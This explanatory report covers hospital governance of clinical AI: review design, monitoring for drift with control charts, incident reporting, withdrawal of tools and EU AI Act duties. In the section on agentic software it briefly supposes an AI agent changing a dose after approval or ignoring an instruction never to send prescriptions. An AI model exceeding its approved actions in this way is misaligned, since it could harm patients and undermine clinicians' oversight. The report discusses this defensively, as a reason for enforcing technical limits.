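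A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% after it was removed. The first and last figures did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout. A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

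AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though it compared only six doctors. Skill loss is thus a reasonable concern but not an established effect. A hospital can track how well staff perform without the tool, and planned downtime would provide both this data and practice for staff.

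### Design choices a hospital controls

*Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance. It does not always improve the final decision. In Everett's trial, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which found that considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than handing a case from one to the other.

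The order in which the clinician and the AI answer can also affect the AI's answer. When clinicians answered first and gave their answers to the software, all three of their diagnoses reappeared in its supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software save its answer before it receives the clinician's. Asking the clinician for an independent judgement first makes most sense for scans and difficult diagnoses. It would defeat the purpose of the discharge tool, because the doctor would have to write the summary anyway.

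Hospitals can limit who sees AI output and how often. The radiology researchers propose showing AI advice only when the clinician is unsure and the AI is confident, since uncertain AI advice harmed performance. The idea is promising, but they derived it from their own data, so a hospital would need to test it. For sepsis, sending alerts to one specialist nurse could spare other staff the false alarms that often lead people to ignore a system. Any limit on alerts needs its own test, as the Boston simulation of silenced repeat alerts showed.

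Rejecting an AI output should take no more effort than accepting it. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes six clicks and a written justification, busy staff will accept more outputs. A short list of reasons, such as "wrong patient group" or "already treated", is enough for the record. Managers should not use this record to rank individual doctors.

Override records contain only errors that somebody noticed, so the hospital also has to sample what staff accepted. Suppose doctors sign 2,000 drafts a month without changes, and a pharmacist rereads 100 of them and finds four with an error the doctor should have corrected. That suggests about 80 such drafts a month, though the true number could be anywhere from 30 to 200. The Kenyan panel's review shows that checking decisions this way can reveal problems, but not that it improves care.

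The trial in Pakistan gives hospitals reason not to rely on general AI courses to train staff. Training on the specific tool seems more useful. Staff could review 20 drafts, some with planted errors, and then see which errors they missed. The hospital would also learn whether its staff can do the review work it assigns them.

### Software that acts by itself

When an agent acts without waiting for approval, nobody has a draft to review. Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, describes agents that the software company Oracle is developing to handle incoming referrals. A hospital can permit an agent to do some steps without the others, such as reading a document, suggesting a destination, placing the referral in a queue or updating a record. Josephson suggests that for a review to be meaningful, the reviewer should see the source and any uncertainty, and be able to correct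 a suggestion before it enters the workflow.

The table applies this approach to an agentic version of the discharge tool. The controls are suggestions.

| Action | Can staff undo a mistake? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Book a follow-up appointment | Usually, if they notice in time | The agent books; a clerk checks a daily list; the agent can't cancel existing appointments |
| Send a patient a message | No, once the patient has read it | Fixed reminders go automatically; a clinician approves anything else |
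| Order a blood test | Yes, until someone takes the sample | A clinician approves; the agent can choose only from a short list |
| Send a prescription | Poorly, once the patient takes the drug | A prescriber approves each drug and dose |
| Submit a bill | Usually, but the same error may affect hundreds of patients | The system holds bills for a day while a coder checks a sample and all large claims |

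A doctor's approval should apply only to the exact action approved. If an AI agent changes a dose after the doctor has approved the prescription, the system should request approval again. However, too many requests will lead doctors to approve them out of habit. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take 100 minutes, and a doctor without that time will approve them without checking. It is better to let the agent do harmless tasks alone and require approval only for actions that could hurt someone.

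The EHR should enforce the limits through the agent's own account, because a language model may fail to follow an instruction such as "never send prescriptions". A separate account also lets staff tell the agent's actions from a doctor's when they review the logs.

Staff can move a referral out of the wrong queue in seconds, but if nobody checks for six weeks, the patient loses those weeks. The hospital therefore needs a review deadline for each kind of action, short enough for staff to catch a mistake before it does harm.

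Clinician approval still matters for AI-drafted messages to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians needed to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them. Newer models may write better replies, but a hospital should see its own edit rates fall before it lets an agent send them without clinician review.

### Blame without power

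Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that the person nearest to a partly automated system may take most of the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. Dr Shah did not choose the discharge tool, can't inspect its training data and may have two minutes per letter, but signed the letter with the wrong dose. On this view, human oversight protects the vendor and the hospital more than the patient. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that the EU's AI Act still leaves clinicians accountable for overseeing systems they often can't verify.

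One approach is to divide responsibility by what each party controls. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* assigns documentation and the validation of updates to developers; local testing, training and monitoring to health organisations; and interpretation for the individual patient to clinicians. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* adds that a health service takes on more responsibility for a tool it endorses than for one a doctor uses informally. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* suggests that organisations may share liability if they deploy untested tools or fail to train staff. These divisions are sensible, but a court need not follow them, and a hospital can formally assign duties without giving anyone time to carry them out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers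 often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

Emanuel's essay points towards the more radical answer of dropping the human check where it adds nothing. That would at least make clear who is in control, but it may reduce patients' trust. In an endoscopy survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought a doctor's oversight was necessary.

A hospital can respond to the objection by testing whether its doctors catch errors planted in the tool's draft letters. If doctors with two minutes per letter miss half the planted dose errors, the hospital should not list their signature as the control for that risk. It can give them more time, have a pharmacist check the doses, or stop the tool from drafting the medication section. If it changes nothing, the managers who accepted the risk should sign their names to that decision.

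## Monitoring, incident reporting and withdrawal

Even after a hospital has tested both a tool and the staff who check its output, performance drift can make the results out of date. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose predictive value fell over time as its false positives rose. A hospital needs to monitor its tools for this kind of decline, collect reports of harm that monitoring misses, and be able to withdraw a tool from use.

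### What changes after launch

The mix of patients changes when a hospital opens a maternity unit or an epidemic arrives. Billing staff may adopt new diagnosis codes, and doctors may start to order a blood test earlier. The vendor may update the software, or the laboratory may replace a machine that supplies the tool's data. Staff also use the tool differently as they get used to it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts were repeated.

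These changes can affect a model in two ways. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* uses the term *dataset drift* for a change in the inputs and *concept drift* for a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. The inputs change if a hospital starts to admit more elderly patients, but a patient with a given age, pulse and blood pressure is as likely to develop sepsis as before. The link changes if a new guideline makes doctors give fluids earlier, because the same blood pressure is then less often followed by shock.

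If only the inputs have changed, the model may still be right about each patient, and the hospital may only need a new alert threshold. Somebody has to recalibrate or retrain the model when the link between inputs and outcomes changes, because its predictions are then wrong. Some events cause both kinds of change. *Continuous assurance* lists new laboratory instruments under dataset drift, but an instrument that reads 10% too high also changes the link, because the same reading now comes from a healthier patient.

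Hospitals can detect a change in a model's inputs within days, but they must know patients' outcomes before they can tell whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model and dataset pairs from several fields, but cautions that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will decline.

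### A monitoring plan, step by step

Vendors often leave monitoring to the buyer. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch. A hospital's own plan for a sepsis alert could have five parts:

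1. *Measure.* The hospital tracks the alert's predictive value, the number of alerts per day, the share of sepsis cases it misses, and how often an input such as a blood count is absent. If an outcome takes months to appear, staff can track an earlier one. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days.
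2. *Sample.* A nurse reviews 100 randomly chosen alerts a month. To find missed cases, the nurse starts from patients whom doctors later diagnosed with sepsis and counts those who had no alert. Reading the charts of patients without alerts would be slow, because in the earlier example only about one in 87 of them had the condition.
3. *Threshold.* The committee decides in advance which results call for an investigation and which call for switching the alert off.
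4. *Owner.* One named person receives the results each month, and another can act on them at night. Joyce and colleagues found that health systems differ on whether the deployment team or the governance team does this work, which matters less than making the assignment clear.
5. *Response.* Staff first check for a broken data feed or a new software version, then for changes in patients and practice. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option after this investigation, since a retrained model would only learn from the faulty data if the feed is broken.

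The sampling method depends on the tool. If software reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist, nobody is likely to notice later if it misses an abnormality. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal.

A vendor can see results from many hospitals, so it may spot a fault sooner than any one of them. But it has an interest in finding that its product works. Feng and Phillips's group expects hospitals and vendors to share the job, but wants an independent body to carry out the monitoring itself.

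### A control chart for the sepsis alert

Monthly results vary by chance, so the hospital needs a way to tell an ordinary bad month from a real decline. Factories have long used *control charts* for this, and hospitals use them in quality improvement. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) applies control charts to a model that predicts blood culture results in emergency patients.

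Suppose that 30% of sepsis alerts were correct in the silent trial, and that a nurse now reviews 100 a month. The usual control limits are three standard deviations ("three sigma") either side of the baseline:

Limits = baseline ± 3 × √[baseline × (1 − baseline) ÷ number reviewed]

The standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The lower limit is about 16%, so a month with 16 or fewer true alerts triggers a review. If nothing has changed, this will happen in about one month in 1,000. The upper limit is about 44%. A result above it is also worth checking, because it might mean an outbreak of infection or a nurse who has started to judge alerts more generously.

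The chart depends on a large enough sample. If the nurse reviewed only 25 alerts a month, the lower limit would be 2.5%, so the chart would give a warning only if none of the 25 were true alerts.

Even with 100 alerts, the chart is slow to detect a moderate decline. If the true predictive value falls from 30% to 20%, the hospital will wait an average of about five months for a result of 16 or fewer. If it falls to 25%, the average wait is about four years. Feng and Phillips's group recommends this simple type, the Shewhart chart, for isolated errors. For lasting shifts, the group recommends other types, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small shortfalls.

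To run one, the nurse could subtract each month's true alerts from 28, a little below the baseline of 30, and keep a running total that never drops below zero. The hospital investigates when the total passes 20. Suppose five months bring 24, 22, 26, 21 and 23 true alerts. None of these is close to 16, but the total rises to 4, 10, 12, 19 and then 24, which triggers a review in the fifth month. With these settings, the chart would detect a fall to 25% in about eight months on average. It would also give more false alarms, roughly one every 25 to 30 years instead of one every 80, which most hospitals could accept.

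Neither chart shows what caused a decline. Feng and Phillips's group also noted in 2022 that very few studies had evaluated how well continuous monitoring works on medical data, and that most of those used simulations or records from a single source.

### When a successful alert looks false

An alert that leads to good treatment can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a tool predicts septic shock, and 30 of every 100 patients it flags would develop it without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases. The records then show only 15 correct alerts per 100, which is below the control limit, so the hospital might switch off the tool even though it helped doctors prevent the other 15 cases.

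Monitoring can also overstate a model's accuracy. For example, a sepsis alert that clinicians can see may prompt them to order antibiotics, and that order makes the patient count as a sepsis case.

The cleanest solution is to withhold the alerts from a random group of patients and track their outcomes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* considers this the best approach statistically but questions its ethics. Withholding alerts is easier to defend when a tool's benefit is unknown, or when it predicts missed appointments, than when staff believe the alerts save lives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also describes such hold-out groups as difficult to use with models that predict readmission or death.

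Another method looks only at patients who did not get the extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can work if the hospital compares patients with similar scores. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because untreated patients mostly have low scores. But among untreated patients with a score of 30%, about 30% should still go into shock.

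In practice, doctors also treat the patients who look worst, so the figure among the untreated might be 20%. The method still works if that gap stays constant, since a later rise from 20% to 30% would reveal a real change. It can fail if doctors start to trust the model more and treat nearly everyone it flags. The few who remain untreated will be unusually healthy, so the model will appear to have changed even though only the doctors' behaviour has. The researchers also simulated how over-trust in a model may delay the detection of a real decline.

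A hospital without a statistician could ask clinicians to review a sample of patients and judge, from what staff knew at the time, whether each one needed urgent assessment. The reviewers should not know which patients had alerts, so the sample has to include some patients without them. Their judgements will be partly subjective, but later treatment can't change what the chart showed at the time of the alert.

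None of these methods measures how much good the alert does. According to *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020), a count of true positives does not represent the number of events the alerts could have prevented. It may be too late to help the patient when the alert arrives, or a doctor may already have begun treatment.

### How often to review

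A monthly chart covers only the things that the hospital chose to measure. A scheduled review can also ask whether anyone still needs the tool, who uses it, and whether staff follow the conditions of approval. The *AI healthcare governance framework* from Alfred Health offers these intervals as examples for hospitals with mature digital systems:

| Risk tier | First year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
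| High | At 3, 6 and 12 months | Every year |
| Moderate | At 6 and 12 months | Every two years |
| Low | Once, within 12 months | As needed, or in routine IT audits |

Some events should bring a review forward. In the Alfred framework, these are a significant drop in performance; evidence of drift or unfair results; an incident linked to the tool; a major update to the model, its data or its use; a regulator's alert or a significant change at the vendor; and complaints from users. The committee can meet at any time to decide whether to retrain, restrict or remove the tool.

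The triggers for review matter more than the intervals between reviews. The discharge tool is in the moderate tier, so after its 12-month review it would not have another for two years, and the vendor could replace the underlying model several times in between. The framework does not define a "significant" drop. Its checklist instead requires the project team to set the thresholds that would lead to a review, retraining or withdrawal (item 6.4). A threshold such as "16 or fewer true alerts in 100" is specific enough for the committee to enforce.

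### Reporting incidents that involve AI

Monitoring can miss harms that nobody thought to measure, so hospitals also rely on people to report them. Patients and families are often the first to notice when care goes wrong, but Joyce and colleagues point out that most clinical AI is invisible to them. A patient may know that a dose was wrong without knowing that it came from software. Staff may not know that a product contains AI, or may blame a colleague for an error caused by the software.

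Suppose a family doctor reports a wrong dose in a discharge letter. The hospital files it as a medication error, talks to the doctor who signed the letter and closes the case. If ten similar reports arrive in a year about ten different doctors, nobody will connect them to the AI discharge tool unless the incident form includes a question about AI.

Duke Health has added an AI flag to its existing safety reporting form, so staff don't have to learn a second system. When someone ticks the flag, a clinical reviewer with AI expertise and a monitor from the governance team join the normal investigation, alongside the tool's two owners. The reviewer records the severity, the root cause, the fix and any harm staff prevented. Serious events go quickly to the leaders of AI governance. Complaints that don't involve a safety event, such as those about a confusing screen, go into a separate log.

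Duke also adjusts its counts for usage so that it can compare tools. Six reports about a tool that wrote 40,000 drafts give a rate of 0.15 per 1,000 drafts, while three reports about a tool that wrote 2,000 give a rate of 1.5, which is ten times as high. A hospital that introduces a flag should expect reports to rise at first, which may only mean that staff have begun to recognise AI events.

Joyce and colleagues also suggest a simple "thumbs down" button for output that looks strange. It takes a second to use, so it can pick up small errors that would never justify a full report. But like override records, it captures only what someone noticed.

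### What the incident counts show

Official counts of AI incidents in hospitals are very low, probably because the reporting systems were not designed to find them. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes a search of a safety system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors found no mention of AI, though staff were using two chat tools to draft clinical notes and summarise care. The department also could not tell which records staff had written with AI, so it had no way to check them for errors afterwards. It now plans to add an AI category to the reporting form.

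The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which runs Pennsylvania's reporting system, found very few reports in which AI caused or contributed to an event. In most of the reports it sampled, AI had detected or tried to prevent a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. In one of the harmful cases, a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were late to identify an urgent finding. The reporting system is large, and *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) covers 326,672 reports from that year. The authority asks staff to include "AI" and the product's name when they describe an event, which would at least make the reports searchable.

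There are more data on medical devices, because US manufacturers and hospitals report problems to the FDA. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, counts at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. One device, a navigation system for sinus surgery, had eight reports in about three years before its maker added AI and at least 100 afterwards. Its current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The reports do not establish causes, and surgeons may have used the device more often after the AI was added.

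Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 FDA reports about devices with machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Near misses are more common than harm in most safety systems, so the low share suggests that people rarely report near misses with these devices.

Recalls also give only a partial picture. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports 113 recalls involving 40 devices (5.8%), with about three-quarters of the recalls due to software problems. But the software problems include ordinary faults such as lost images, and some of the other recalls concerned batteries and locks. Most documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, so a fault in the discharge tool would probably never appear in these figures.

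Direct checks find many more problems than incident reports do. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers read the records of 1,469 visits and found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 (7.8%). In 67 cases the advice reached the final notes. The tool also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. These figures count errors and corrections in advice, not injuries, and the later trial of such a tool in Kenya found no significant difference in treatment failure. Still, a hospital that has received no incident reports should check a sample of cases before it concludes that a tool is safe.

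### Pausing and withdrawing a tool

A hospital does not always have to choose between keeping a tool and removing it. For the discharge tool, the options might be:

| Response | What the hospital does | What staff do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Stops the tool from drafting the medication section | Doctors write that section from the drug chart |
| Roll back | Returns to the last version that passed its tests | Doctors use the older version and watch for its known faults |
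| Pause | Turns the tool off until someone finds the fault | Doctors write every summary themselves |
| Withdraw | Ends its use for good | The hospital restores the old process or buys another tool |

In April 2020, the AI governing committee at the University of Michigan's hospital had Epic's sepsis model switched off because it was producing spurious alerts. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, as Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. This concept drift happened too quickly for an annual review to catch.

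When a hospital pauses an AI tool, it has to give staff instructions. If nobody tells the nurses that the sepsis alert is off, they may assume that no alert means no sign of sepsis. The Patient Safety Authority's newsletter describes a similar failure in a paging system that did not involve AI. At about 10 p.m. on a Sunday, a nurse noticed that her pager had stopped receiving heart-monitor alarms. The whole hospital had lost them, but no other unit had realised. She tested the other pagers, posted a colleague at the monitor to watch every patient, and alerted the engineers, who had the alarms working again by 12.30 a.m. To detect a similar failure in an AI alert, a hospital could send a test alert every day and investigate if it does not arrive.

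The fallback also needs enough staff. With the discharge tool, a doctor with 12 discharges might spend 54 minutes editing drafts. Without it, the same work would take three hours if each summary takes 15 minutes to write. The plan should specify who covers the extra two hours or so, or which letters can wait until morning. Joyce and colleagues want a substitute workflow ready before launch, and the Alfred checklist includes a continuity plan (item 5.3) and a removal plan (item 6.6). A hospital can test these plans during the scheduled downtime that helps staff keep their skills.

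After pausing a tool, the hospital has to find the patients whom the fault may have affected. It can do this only if the record shows which version of the tool produced each draft. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retesting a changed tool before reactivation when the change warrants it. Retesting should be the rule for a tool that the hospital paused over safety.

The hospital may also have to withdraw a tool that works. A vendor can go out of business, or staff can stop using a product that still costs money and needs security updates. The owner should then shut off the data feeds and the vendor's access, keep the logs in case a patient complains later, and record the reasons for the withdrawal in the AI register.

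### When the vendor changes a generative model

A vendor can replace the language model inside a product without changing how the screen looks, and can also change the product's functions. During the VA inspectors' review, neither of the department's chat tools could search the web. The department later reported that one of them, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, now could. Tests run before that change would not cover answers that draw on web pages.

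*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns responsibility for drift and system stability to the developer, and for safety in the clinical workflow to the adopting organisation. This division is reasonable, but a change the developer considers an improvement can still harm a particular hospital's work. For example, an updated model might write shorter, clearer summaries but leave out a drug that the family doctor needs to know about.

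To detect this, the hospital can keep a fixed set of 100 past stays for which clinicians have agreed on the correct list of medicines. Staff run the set through the tool before each update, and once a month in case the vendor changes the tool without notice. They compare the two versions stay by stay. If the new version omits a medicine in 12 stays that the old one got right, and corrects three that the old one got wrong, the difference is probably not due to chance. Staff should run each stay several times. They should not give the set to the vendor, who could tune the product to it.

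Past stays can't reveal problems with new drugs or new kinds of patient, so someone also has to read current drafts. The control chart works here too. If 5% of drafts normally have an error that matters and a pharmacist reads 100 a month, the upper limit is about 11.5%, so 12 or more such drafts trigger a review. Software can check every draft for simpler signs, such as the length of the medication section or a drug on the patient's chart that is missing from the letter. A length check would probably have caught the discharge tool's update within a day or two.

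If doctors start editing a smaller share of drafts, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may be reading them less carefully. Planting errors in some drafts to see whether doctors catch them can help to tell which.

General chat tools have no fixed task to test. The VA inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 of them clinical, and nobody had centrally selected or evaluated them. An update to the tools could improve the output of one prompt and worsen that of another. The department required testing and monitoring for its AI scribe but not for the chat tools, though staff used many of the prompts for similar work. Department leaders justified this by comparing the chat tools to a search engine, but VA OIG rejected the comparison because the tools write new text. The department has agreed to produce guidance on testing and monitoring them by April 2027.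 In the meantime, a hospital in the same position could choose its ten most common clinical prompts, test them after each change, and tell staff not to use the others for patient care.

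## Laws, accreditation and national standards

The OECD and WHO principles are voluntary for hospitals, but they become duties when a legislature, accreditor, funder or professional regulator adopts them. These bodies have different powers.

| Route | Whom it binds | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Everyone within its scope | Compliance, through fines or an order to stop using a tool | Slow to write and to change |
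| Accreditation | Organisations that apply for it | Changes to policies and practice, on pain of losing accredited status | An organisation can often decline to take part |
| Funding conditions | Organisations that take the money | Almost anything the funder has legal power to ask for | Weak if the funder rarely checks |
| Professional rules | Individual clinicians | Good practice, on pain of losing the licence | Can't make a hospital give clinicians time to check |

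The US Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its output. A board that follows this advice can discipline a doctor who signs an AI-drafted letter with a wrong dose, but it has no power over the hospital, even if the hospital allowed the doctor two minutes per letter.

Few governments have gone far beyond principles. The OECD's 2026 report on scaling AI in health found that 18% of its 38 member countries (about seven) had a health AI strategy, 18% (about seven) had an oversight body, 11% (about four) had updated their procurement guidelines and 3% (about one) had legislation. The legislation figure probably counts only laws specific to AI in health, because the European Union's AI Act already applies to the 22 OECD members in the EU.

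### What the EU AI Act requires of a hospital

Most of a hospital's duties under the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that need not match the hospital's own risk tiers. A tool can fall into this category in two ways. Under Annex I of the Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale. This probably includes the sepsis alert. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, decisions about who is eligible for public health services, and some kinds of staff management.

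The discharge tool might fall outside both if it only condenses notes and its maker claims no medical purpose for it. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) class appointment scheduling as minimal risk, with no specific legal requirements, so the high-risk duties might not apply to the scheduling tool that double-books appointments.

The table lists the main duties of a deployer. All but the last come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the legal text, and the last comes from Article 27.

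| Duty | What the hospital must do | High-risk systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Proper use | Follow the provider's instructions, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative | All |
| Human oversight | Assign it to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | All |
| Monitoring | Watch how the tool operates; if it may be unsafe even when staff follow the instructions, suspend it and tell the vendor and the authorities | All |
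| Serious incidents | Tell the vendor immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | All |
| Logs | Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months | All |
| Informing staff | Tell affected workers and their representatives before using the tool on them | All those used at work |
| Informing patients | Tell people when the tool makes or helps to make decisions about them | Annex III only |
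| Impact assessment | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use | Most Annex III uses, if the hospital is a public body or provides a public service |

The oversight duty requires more than a policy that a clinician must "review" the output, because the reviewer also needs authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom to call next. It would also include a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A hospital that has named someone who can switch the sepsis alert off at night has done much of this work. It will need that person anyway because the duty to suspend an unsafe tool also applies outside office hours.

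The legal minimum for keeping logs is six months, but the cumulative sum chart described earlier would take about eight months on average to detect a moderate decline in the sepsis alert's performance. By then, a hospital that kept only the minimum would have deleted the logs from when the decline began. The duty to keep logs also covers only those under the hospital's control, so a hospital whose vendor stores them needs a contract term that gives it access.

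A hospital must tell patients about a triage tool listed in Annex III, but Article 26 does not require this for a sepsis alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The right to an explanation of a decision in Article 86 has the same limit. Data protection law may still require the hospital to give some information about the alert, and the hospital can choose to give more. A separate rule, in force since August 2026, requires the provider of a chatbot, including a hospital that builds its own, to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI.

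Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights assessment for only some high-risk systems. A public hospital would have to do one for a triage tool, but not for a cancer detection tool that is high-risk solely as a medical device. Dennstädt and colleagues, however, list the assessment among the requirements for high-risk systems in general, and use a breast cancer tool as their worked example. The assessment describes how and for how long the hospital will use the tool, which groups it may affect, what could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, hospitals can reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment.

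The same law weakens the duty on AI literacy, which covers every AI system and not just high-risk ones. Deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. This change seems bad for hospitals, because a short general course could satisfy the duty and, as the trial in Pakistan suggests, would probably do little to protect patients.

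A more useful change addresses the conflict between fairness and privacy by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must first establish that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep other parties from seeing the data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Under this provision, a hospital with few patients in a minority group could therefore study its own records but couldn't pool the ethnicity data with another hospital's, though it could still share results that identify nobody. The provision doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

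Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the lower figure applies, so a private clinic with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €300,000. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so some public hospitals may face no fine.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 to products such as medical devices. The July 2026 law postponed both dates. Guidance written before that law, including that of Dennstädt and colleagues, may still give August 2026 as the deadline.

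| Systems | High-risk duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. They also concluded that the burden of compliance was heavier than expected.

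Older systems have an exemption that could last for years. If a vendor sold the first unit of a system before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. A private hospital could buy a sepsis alert in 2030 and owe none of the duties in Article 26, provided the vendor launched that version before August 2028 and has not significantly changed its design. Since vendors often update AI products, many of these systems will presumably lose the exemption sooner. A hospital should ask whether the vendor regards replacing the underlying language model as a significant change, because such a change would trigger the hospital's duties too.

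The 2028 date for medical devices may never take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's Annex I. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the Act's high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act to impose them. The deployer duties in Article 26 would also no longer apply, because that article is not among the few that the amended Act applies to products in that part. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the proposal, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union.

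A hospital planning for 2028 therefore can't be sure that these duties will apply to its sepsis alert. Oversight by a named person, monitoring and a way to suspend the tool are worth having either way. The hospital could reasonably wait before paying consultants to prepare documents that only the AI Act requires.

### Accreditation in the United States

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets many of the conditions for payment. If the Commission required AI governance for accreditation, most hospitals would have a strong financial reason to comply.

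In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and health system group, published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It has seven elements: policies and governance structures, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and education and training. The two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks explaining how to carry out each element, and then a voluntary certification.

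The seven elements cover most of the processes a hospital needs, and a hospital without a programme could use them to plan its first year. They don't settle difficult choices, such as how large a performance gap between patient groups should stop a purchase. Because the guidance is voluntary, a surveyor can't withhold accreditation from a hospital that ignores it. A voluntary certificate would probably attract mainly hospitals that already govern AI well, unless insurers or purchasers began to ask for it.

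URAC, another US accreditor, already offers health AI accreditation, with separate standards for developers and users. It drew on advice from 25 technology and health organisations. In Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, says applicants have to explain how they vet, rate and monitor tools, and how feedback leads to changes. He adds that they don't need 27 full-time staff to give a good answer. This makes the scheme more accessible to small organisations, but a convincing plan is weaker evidence of effective oversight than a year of monitoring results.

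Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx were the first three organisations to earn the accreditation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation*. Guidehealth was accredited as both a developer and a user of tools that support population health and value-based care, in which payment depends partly on results. None of the three is a hospital, so their accreditation shows little about how the standards would work on a ward.

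Gaikwad (2026), who has been through URAC's accreditation process, credits the programme in *Under the Microscope* with ensuring trustworthy governance of AI in health care workflows and decisions. Organisations that seek accreditation benefit when others respect it, so a comparison of error rates before and after accreditation would be more persuasive than a participant's judgement.

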